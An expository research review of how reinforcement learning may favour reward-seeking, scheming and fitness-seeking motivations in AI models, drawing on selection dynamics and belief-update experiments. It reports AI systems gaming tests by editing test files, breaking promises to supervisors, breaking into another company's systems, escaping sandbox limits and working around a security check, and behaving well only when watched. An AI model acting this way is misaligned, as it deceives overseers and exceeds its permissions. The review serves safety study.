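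### Which patterns gain influence

In the behavioral selection model (2025), many cognitive patterns jointly produce an AI system's decisions. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the system that affects its actions, such as a circuit for grabbing trash or a habit of testing after every edit. Each pattern gains or loses influence according to the behavior it causes. In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions because they seem likely to bring about some result.

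Suppose a developer scores a coding model by the number of tests it passes, and one test wrongly accepts only 5 when the correct answer is 6. A model motivated only to write correct code returns 6 and fails that test, while a model motivated to pass tests returns 5 and scores higher. Reward therefore works against the developer's intention wherever the grader makes a mistake that a model can predict. The developer can reduce this pressure by fixing the test, or by changing the instruction to ask openly for whatever passes, so that an obedient model also returns 5. The second approach is known as inoculation prompting.

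Very different motivations could earn near-perfect scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety nonprofit, describes three families of them:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something that leads directly to selection. The usual example is a reward-seeker, which aims at a high score on the current attempt.
- Schemers aim at something that being selected would help them achieve, such as holding power years later. They score well in training in order to keep their influence.
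- Mixtures of local habits have no overall aim. One habit might satisfy tests while another pleases the rating model.

All three could behave identically on the training tasks. They might differ in what Redwood Research calls an honest test, where developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated container and tell it so. A reward-seeker would set its score to the maximum even if it expected the developers to discard the model afterward, because only the present attempt matters to it. A schemer would probably decline the offer so that it isn't discarded. An influence-seeker, a kind of fitness-seeker that gives up reward when this helps it shape the deployed model's behavior, would probably decline too. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to notice reward-seekers early, provided the model believes the offer. Training against such tests might only teach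 a model to disbelieve them, or might favor influence-seekers, which are harder to spot.

We can't use scores to choose between the families, so we need other considerations. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "pursue the score only while it serves my plan". If the plan and the score never conflict in training, nothing maintains this reasoning, and Redwood Research suggests that it might disappear and leave a plain fitness-seeker. But there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, so training might be more likely to produce a schemer. Local habits are faster than either because they require no thought about graders, but they give a model little guidance on an unfamiliar task. These arguments are hard to weigh because each rests on an intuition about what is simple or fast inside a network. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers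 will arise.

### From 2% to 53% in 40 updates

Selection can quickly make a rare pattern common. Suppose reasoning about what the grader will accept appears in 2% of a model's attempts, and each update multiplies its odds by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. The odds are the share of attempts with the pattern divided by the share without it, so they start at 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. Forty updates multiply them by $e^{4}$, or about 54.6, raising them to about 1.114. The share is then 1.114 / 2.114, or about 53%.

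| Updates | Share of attempts with the pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 13.1% |
| 30 | 29.1% |
| 40 | 52.7% |
| 60 | 89.2% |
| 80 | 98.4% |

A developer who checked after ten updates would see a rise of about three percentage points and might well ignore it. A pattern that began a hundred times rarer, in one attempt in 5,000, would take only about twice as long to reach half of all attempts, at about 85 updates instead of 39.

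The factor of $e^{0.1}$ depends on how much better the pattern does than its alternatives. In replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, the share $p_i$ of type $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

where $f_i$ is the fitness of that type and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness of the population. For two competing types, the average cancels out, and the logarithm of the odds grows at the rate $f_1 - f_2$. If attempts with the pattern succeed 60% of the time and other attempts 50%, the gap is 0.1, and an update of size 1 gives the factor in the example. With half the gap, or updates half as large, the pattern would take 80 updates to reach 53%. If the pattern did worse than the alternatives, its odds would shrink instead.

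Real training is less simple. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a law for GRPO in which rare patterns grow more slowly. They write it for the share of bad solutions, but the same form covers any pattern with a single competitor:

$$\dot{p} = \eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the fitness of each type is its average advantage. The logarithm of the odds now grows in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 when the share is 2% and 0.25 when it is 50%. If the fitness gap is constant, growth is about 13 times slower at the start than at the halfway point, because the training program can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it. If the odds grew by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ per update only at the halfway point, and more slowly at other shares, the climb from 2% to 53% would take about 143 updates.

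### What pretraining leaves behind

The starting share can also determine which of two equally successful patterns comes to dominate. The research group Geodesic demonstrates this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, using a model with three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Each action gets a push equal to its advantage multiplied by its probability. The two good actions have equal advantages, so the more common one gets the larger push and becomes more common still. When the training program samples only a few attempts per update, chance in the first rounds can determine which action dominates, even if both start out equally common. Rad and colleagues found the same winner-take-all behavior in their model.

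Geodesic also considered a model that can either do its tasks faithfully, which works on 80% of them, or use a hack that always works. If the model starts out using both equally often, training moves it toward the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work faithfully, but the hack still earns more reward, so enough further training moves the model toward it. On this account, good habits from earlier training can delay bad behavior but don't remove the pressure toward it.

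Large training runs also give rare patterns many chances to appear. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A pattern that occurred once in a million attempts would have appeared about a hundred times. It still might not have become common unless those attempts scored well above the others at the same tasks.

Training cannot reinforce a pattern that never appears. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. This may be why many current models finish training without adopting hacks that would have raised their scores.

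*how does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that reinforcement learning does more than choose among the characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read and a less faithful guide to what the model does, which we would not expect if training only chose among humanlike characters. A real network could also combine several common habits into a strategy that it would never have produced in one piece at the start. Rad and colleagues' model does not capture this possibility, because it treats each pattern as a fixed unit, and a pattern that starts at zero stays there.

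### Traits that spread without anyone rewarding them

A pattern can also spread because it happens to accompany something useful, as when a written plan gets credit for a repair that succeeded for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact expression for how the average level of any trait changes in one update. It has the form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

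$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\,\omega\,\Delta s\,]$$

$T$ is the average level of the trait, and $s$ is how much of the trait an attempt shows. $\omega$ is the factor by which the update changes that attempt's probability. The covariance is positive if attempts that become more likely tend to show more of the trait. The other term accounts for changes in the trait score that the same attempt would get after the update. Such changes can happen when researchers measure a trait in a model's internal activity, which training may rearrange. If they can measure the trait from the text alone, the term is zero.

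In the example with the 2% pattern, $s$ is 1 for attempts that contain the pattern and 0 for the rest. The first update multiplies the probability of attempts with the pattern by 1.103 and of those without it by 0.998. The covariance is 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.103 − 0.998) = 0.0021, so the share of attempts with the pattern rises from 2.0% to about 2.2%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, with half a billion parameters, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggested answer from another person, and they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions.

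Nobody had rewarded agreement itself, yet the models carried the habit of agreeing with suggestions over to questions where it hurt their performance. Agreeing probably helped them in training, though, because a model that gets many sums wrong can raise its score on four-option questions by following a suggestion that is right half the time. Outcome rewards clearly produced an unwanted disposition here, but a habit of copying suggestions is very different from pursuing a goal.

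The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. Soubki and colleagues could compute the estimates only after each update, because they needed the probabilities that the updated model assigned to each answer. The equation shows how selection changed a trait, but to forecast which traits the next training run will spread, researchers also need a theory of which traits will go together with success.

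### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A 2026 post called *Physics of RL* proposes one such theory. It describes a toy model that sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, depending on whether the AI system reasons about how to get reward. For each training environment, the toy model tracks how often such reasoning appears, how well the system does with it, and how well it does without it. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice and can eventually reach perfect scores. The result depends mainly on three quantities:

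- The skill gap is how much better reward-seeking attempts do than ordinary ones at the start.
- Learnability is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much practice in one environment affects behavior or skill in another.

When a model trains in a single environment, reward-seeking competes with ordinary skill at the task. Suppose reasoning about the grader helps with a coding task at first, but the model soon learns to do the task directly. Reasoning about the grader then no longer gives an advantage, and training stops selecting for it. Reward-seeking wins if its early lead is large and ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also win without an early lead if it improves much faster than ordinary skill.

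Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking because it may transfer between them. Knowing one library's quirks helps little elsewhere, but the question of what a grader will accept arises in software repair, web search and slide design. If reward-seeking gives an average advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill, then beyond some number of environments it becomes dominant even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed showed the same general trend.

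This could happen even if developers don't increase the total amount of training. Suppose a run has 200 updates, each of which adds 0.1 to a pattern's log-odds in the environment where the update takes place. If the pattern is general, each update also adds 0.01 in every other environment. If all 200 updates take place in one environment, a local pattern and a general one would each gain 20 there, enough to take either from 2% to nearly 100%. If the updates are spread equally over 20 environments, the local pattern gains only 1.0 in its own environment, while the general one gains 1.0 + 1.9 = 2.9 in each. Starting from 2%, the local pattern reaches 5% and the general one 27%. This toy model ignores competition between the patterns, but it illustrates how varied training can leave each local pattern with little reinforcement. The result matters for the services model because companies have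 good commercial reasons to vary their training.

The most systematic attempt to measure such pressures is Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that van der Weij and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and by how much, so that developers could act on the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers tested it across training pipelines and models. The paper came from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, with collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

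### From a general strategy to a goal of its own

Many strategies that transfer well are skills rather than goals. One commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example, since it helps in many environments and has nothing to do with wanting reward. Reading error messages carefully and checking one's work are similar. If varied training favors whatever transfers, it favors these skills too, so evidence that general strategies spread would not by itself show that goals spread.

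The toy model also omits the general habit of working out what the user wants and doing it, because it compares reward-seeking only with largely local skills. That habit, too, helps on nearly every task, and developers usually train it into a model before agentic training begins. When the grader rewards exactly the instructed behavior, instruction-following and reward-seeking earn the same score, so whichever is more common at the start should tend to win. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something other than the instructed behavior.

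So much depends on what kind of mistakes the grader makes. Rad and colleagues studied random mistakes, in which a grader sometimes passes a wrong answer or fails a right one. In their theory, a model still learns to answer correctly as long as the grader is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, and the errors only slow it down. They found the same boundary in experiments where they deliberately corrupted the rewards for programming tasks. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous, because a model that reasons about the grader can learn to exploit them. A test suite that always misses a certain kind of fault gives reward-seeking an advantage that random noise does not.

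Outcome rewards might favor goal pursuit even with a perfect grader. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them. This is plausible for long tasks, where a model that anticipates the effects of its actions can avoid mistakes that would ruin the result. A commenter replied that developers could also score the means, for instance by giving credit only for good results that come from principled reasoning. Reasoning about consequences can serve whatever goal the instruction supplies, so the argument supports persistence within a task much better than it supports an aim that carries over between tasks.

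Local habits may also be enough to earn high reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that, in the extreme case, a model could memorize a good action for every training situation without representing reward. This would not work for long tasks with unpredictable tool results, but training may be less varied than one would expect from the number of environments. If thousands of coding tasks use the same kind of test-based grading, a single habit for dealing with tests could cover them all. Another commenter objected that the toy model needs a complexity penalty. A model that reasons about the grader must still know how to repair astropy, so if thinking about reward mostly relies on that local skill, more practice at repairs might be an easier way to improve.

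The toy model's other assumptions are unrealistic too, as *Physics of RL* acknowledges. The model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, classes every attempt as either containing it or not, and adds up transfer from different environments linearly. It also assumes that getting better at ordinary work doesn't improve attempts that involve thinking about reward, though in a real model both kinds of attempt would draw on much of the same knowledge. Relaxing this last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, so not all of the simplifications exaggerate the danger. The post proposes experiments in which researchers would set the skill gap and measure transfer directly, but its own results come from equations and simulations.

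Even a model confirmed to be reward-seeking might not be dangerous. *Physics of RL* counts a model as reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and then acts accordingly, whatever form that reasoning takes. A model that asked itself what a good grader would reward could behave well in ordinary use, while one that treated the grading software as something to tamper with would be much more worrying. A commenter pointed out that whether a model plans ahead is easily confused with whether it sees the reward process as part of the world it can change. A model could forcefully pursue a badly specified objective, such as increasing a user's step count, without ever thinking about its own reward.

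We can learn little from training scores about which of these models we have. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an aligned pattern and a misaligned one completed the training task equally often but led to different behavior elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern produced good behavior outside training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers still lack a principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behavior in new environments. Experiments on real models have not settled the question either. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported a reward-seeking effect, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

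It is also unclear how far ahead a reward-seeker would look. In basic reinforcement learning, the training program reinforces each action according to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onward. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every action in an attempt has the same return. Redwood Research points out that training then cannot distinguish a model that cares about the whole attempt from one that chooses each action only for that action's return. Neither would have any reason to sacrifice the current attempt for a later one, so a reward-seeker's aim could be limited in time even though no client had asked for that limit. In a short repair job, it would have little room for ambitious plans. But if it treated a deployment of several months as a single attempt, it could have the time and the incentive to gain control over how people scored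 its work.

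## What measurements of trained models show

The reward-seeking effect that vigji could not reproduce in Olmo 3 comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards and measured how differently the copies then behaved. If a model only tries to do what its users or developers want, these beliefs should have little effect on its behavior.

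### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The researchers generated fictional documents, such as style guides, training manuals and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 9,000 each. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate an example. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

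An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference. One test model learned that EU law favored comprehensions and concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favor them too. A model that knows only the grader's preference could also assume that users share it. Giving the two parties opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

Models can recognize a test when the prompt states the grader's preference, though stating it would have been simpler. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and sided with the user. Another model wrote that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that.

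The size of the effect is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is how often a behavior occurs in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is how often it occurs in the copy that believes the opposite. Logarithms of odds allow comparisons between behaviors that start out common and behaviors that start out rare.

To test their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

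They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems but weaker or uncertain on a set of realistic agentic programming exercises, which most resemble a coding agent's work.

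The researchers also tested honesty, since quotation marks and loops are harmless matters of style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task. One copy of the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

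| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped this, although that copy also believed that its developers' leadership cared more about finishing the task. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they contained so much about honesty. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint also showed a much wider gap than the early one.

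This is evidence of carry-over between tasks. Nobody asked the model to please a grader in the promise test, but its beliefs about the grader largely determined whether it kept its promise. At least for this model, the result is evidence against Drexler's claim that reward shapes a system without becoming its aim. It is much weaker evidence about how broad the model's aims are, because getting a good score on the current task requires only limited effects on the world.

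Højmark and colleagues caution that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training and follow ordinary habits in conversation. They tested models mostly on short, simple programming tasks, and the trend comes from a single training run. Their method also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer. More capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs, which would make the measurement unreliable.

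Other companies' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unwritten reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was contributing to the model's scores.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

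Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish thinking about the grader from cheating, since a model can do either without the other. Meinke supervised the o3 experiment.

| | Takes an unintended action that scores well | Does what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what will score well | Writes the tests' expected answers into the code, having concluded that this pays | Considers the same trick, expects a grader to catch it, and refrains |
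| Does not reason about scoring | A program in a boat-racing game goes in circles collecting points | Repairs the fault without thinking about scores |

A model that avoids misbehaving only because it expects a grader to catch it will look well behaved as long as people check its work. Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Fixing a faulty test would stop the boat from circling, but it wouldn't change this model's motive.

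Meinke cites the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of such generalization. Training had presumably never rewarded breaking into another company's systems, but the agents did so while pursuing a high score. METR's investigation also found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. But because the agents were in an evaluation, the setting gave them a score to pursue. The incident is therefore clearer evidence of persistence and breadth than of an aim they would also have in a job with no score.

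Training a model to hack can also make it more reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues ran the belief experiment on these versions and on the original models. They measured how far each model shifted toward the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained by Redwood. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for Redwood's version.

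The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than that one trick. This is further evidence of carry-over, and it comes from comparing a model before and after a known kind of training. The difference between the two models also matched Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 comes from another company, so documents about OpenAI's grader and leadership may have been less relevant to it.

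### Why Olmo 3 might differ

Olmo 3 is useful for checking the o3 result because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 checkpoints are private, so outsiders cannot examine the o3 result in the same way. vigji ran the replication during ARENA, a course in AI safety research, and released the code, the documents and every test output.

Olmo 3 is fairly small, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a larger model might develop a clearer representation of its grader. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the unmodified Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and shifted by only 2 points.

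The training tasks probably matter more. Selection theory predicts that varied tasks with exploitable graders favor reward-seeking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model where hacking was possible, after introducing it to the hacks through synthetic documents. The model became one of the most misaligned in the study, including on tests unrelated to the hack. Olmo 3's ordinary training may have offered fewer opportunities to hack.

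The amount of training may matter too. Olmo 3.1's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differs from Olmo 3's only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the longer training roughly doubled how often the model's output mentioned that someone might be testing it. Recognizing a possible test differs from trying to please a grader, but both require the model to reason about who is judging its work. If reward-seeking also develops late, training for the published Olmo 3 checkpoints may have ended too early for it to appear.

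The replication could have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. The o3 and Olmo 3 experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. A better test would extend Olmo's training, vary only its tasks, and repeat the belief experiment at each stage.

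For now, the two results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so. Meinke makes a stronger claim, that models are now "pretty convergently reward-seeking". This may be true of the leading commercial models, which are trained on more tasks and for longer.

### Instrumental subgoals at 16 stages of training

Olmo 3 also provides some of the most detailed evidence on instrumental subgoals, which are subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The prompts cover a model evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behavior, deceiving others and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o judged whether each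 response expressed this sort of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Instrumental reasoning therefore became less common over most of the reinforcement learning run. Of the 76 prompts, 13 produced such reasoning in the fine-tuned model but not in the final one, and 3 did the reverse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell similarly, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last.

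The early rise is less certain. Much of it came from preference training, before this stage of reinforcement learning began. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked. Prompt wording does not seem to explain the overall pattern, since features such as overtly harmful language accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

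Growing awareness of tests might explain some of the decline. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, stated suspicion of being tested rose during fine-tuning, fell sharply during preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. The rate of instrumental reasoning moved roughly the other way, rising when suspicion fell and eventually falling as suspicion returned. A model that suspects a test may avoid incriminating answers. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response could also have lowered the later scores if the later checkpoints reasoned longer and reached the limit before proposing anything.

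These results mainly provide evidence about breadth, because the subgoals involve effects well beyond an ordinary task. They provide less evidence about carry-over, since many of the prompts already mention shutdown or deception, and almost none about persistence, because the model wrote one response and took no actions. Alparslan and colleagues also describe this kind of reinforcement learning as checking a response against a known answer or a set of tests, which is closer to single-answer training than to long attempts with tools.

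### Keeping to an assigned goal

Tests of goal drift check whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given when it is tempted to pursue another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set each model's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, each model received news and emails that contained reasons to pursue the other goal but no direct instruction to switch.

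The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal. If a model invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. With a simple prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift. With that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens.

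Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a profit goal and a forceful prompt, running each model ten times. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models, which came from four companies, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. More reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, though the models also differ in size, pretraining and many other respects.

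Models had more trouble staying on goal when they inherited a misleading history. When a newer model took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps of drift, the versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued the drift and often increased it. Models with reasoning did better, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned fully to the original goal. In a variant with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Many others identified the right goal and bought the right stocks but did not sell the old ones.

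Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt partway through some runs, from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept maximizing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. Persistence was a fault here because the client's goal had changed. The old goal carried over through the record of earlier steps, so this persistence is weak evidence about whether the weights hold lasting goals.

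Long-running services often need such records. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one copy of a model might take up an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to others through shared text or memory. The trading experiments show a mild version of this, in which a capable agent picks up a weaker agent's mistake, but they do not show an agent inventing a broader goal of its own.

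Resisting temptation is also different from making a full effort. In tests of gathering information, careful thinking and carrying out plans, Everitt and colleagues found that most models in early 2025 did not fully use their abilities on the task they were given. Arghal and colleagues tested their grid-navigating agent's abilities before judging it, because repeated failure can come from a lack of skill. Low persistence in an old model may therefore be a poor guide to what a later one will do.

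### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' early use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back.

In one case, the user's instructions conflicted with a benchmark's published rules about where to post a result. The model followed the published rules and spent about an hour getting past restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security check.

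OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this behavior. Shorter tests give a model less time to find a weakness, and a safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence of acceptable-looking steps. The o3 experiment also warrants caution because its tasks were mostly short, and reward-seeking might have quite different consequences in a job that lasts days.

The incidents show strong persistence and breadth, since the model affected systems outside its assigned workspace. They are weak evidence of carry-over, because the model's actions served its current task. They also do not show a model acting unasked, because an employee had started each job, just as researchers had assigned the tasks in the drift and belief experiments. Szeider's experiment with idle agents comes closer to testing whether models act unasked.

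OpenAI does not report how often these failures occurred. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

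### What later training changes

OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions, because it had found that its models became worse at this during long runs. The resulting model stayed aligned for longer. Some of the unwanted behavior may therefore have occurred because the model lost track of a restriction, which is easier to correct than a lasting aim that conflicts with the restriction. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from this training and how much from the monitor.

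Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good dispositions directly. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved behavior in many other situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using open models and their own training data. They updated GPT-OSS-20B 100 times, each time using 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 attempts. The model improved in subject areas left out of the training and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful character.

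Carry-over of this kind is compatible with the services model. The gains were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these newer models, which may also have had less room to improve.

It is harder to tell whether later training removes reward-seeking or only hides it. In March 2026 OpenAI published reasoning in which a model wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation. If such a model behaves well because it thinks it is being monitored, it could stop when it thinks it isn't. A researcher discussing *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* said the biggest question was how much the later training undoes the reasoning about reward and how much it only masks it, and judged that reasoning "definitely not completely undone".

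Reward-seeking may make alignment training less effective. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A reward-seeking model could learn what graders want in the training situations and keep its motive. It would also do well on alignment tests that it recognized, so we cannot tell from better scores like those of GPT-OSS-20B whether the motive has changed. It would be more informative to run the belief experiment before and after the training. If the training had weakened the motive, the two copies should behave more alike afterward, even when they disagree about what the grader wants.

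## Whether trained agent models still perform bounded tasks

A model that pursues its grader's approval could still provide a bounded service. If its only goal is a high score on the current task, nothing that happens after grading can help it reach that goal. Drexler expected safety to come mainly from such limits, so it matters whether the tasks companies now give their models still have them. The LessWrong definition of an AI service mentions limits on results, resources and time, but not how to check them.

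### Five criteria

Drexler never drew up a checklist, but his 2019 report contains the material for one. He observed that engineers normally set objectives with a limited purpose, scope of action, budget and range of permissible side effects. Software for self-driving cars drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. Together with what he wrote about learning, optimization and goals, this gives five criteria for a bounded task:

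1. The deliverable is finite, so the client can tell when the work is complete.
2. Time and computing power have a cap.
3. The system can affect only what the task requires, such as one project's files.
4. The system places no value on anything that happens after the task.
5. Learning is separate from performance, so doing one task does not change the system that does the next.

Keeping learning separate from performing tasks is standard practice in AI, because each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. We expect capable people to learn on the job, but we would still recognize the intelligence of Drexler's hypothetical brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories.

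An engineer can check most of the criteria from outside by reading the instruction, the budget, the permissions and whatever the system stores. The exception is how much the system values later events, which depends on the model itself and isn't directly recorded in any log.

### Why optimization might remove off-task planning

Drexler argued that a well-trained system would meet even this criterion, because strong optimization makes a system narrower. A competitive race car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers, because its design leaves out whatever isn't needed for racing.

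Applied to AI, the argument starts from an objective that doesn't reward distant or later effects, so training doesn't select for them. Planning for such effects still uses computation, so if the objective penalizes computation, training favors systems that don't do it. If the objective also penalizes unintended effects that people care about, stronger optimization reduces those effects too. Drexler saw a further advantage, because a system with no capacity to spare for off-task plans would also have none for harmful plans that nobody had thought of.

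The argument depends on penalizing extra computation. Suppose a model attempts a repair four times and passes the tests every time, but in two of the attempts it also makes unrelated plans. If only success counts, all four attempts score 1, every advantage is zero, and training does not discourage the off-task planning. If the developer subtracts 0.05 from each of those two attempts for the extra computation, the scores are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.975, so the focused attempts get an advantage of +0.025 and the others −0.025. Over many updates, the off-task planning should become rarer.

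However, the penalty for computation removes only planning that adds less to the expected score than the penalty subtracts. Suppose that gaining access to a second computer raises the chance of passing from 50% to 60% and incurs the same 0.05 penalty. The expected score rises by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so training reinforces the plan. To discourage plans that help with the task but harm other people, a developer must also penalize the side effects.

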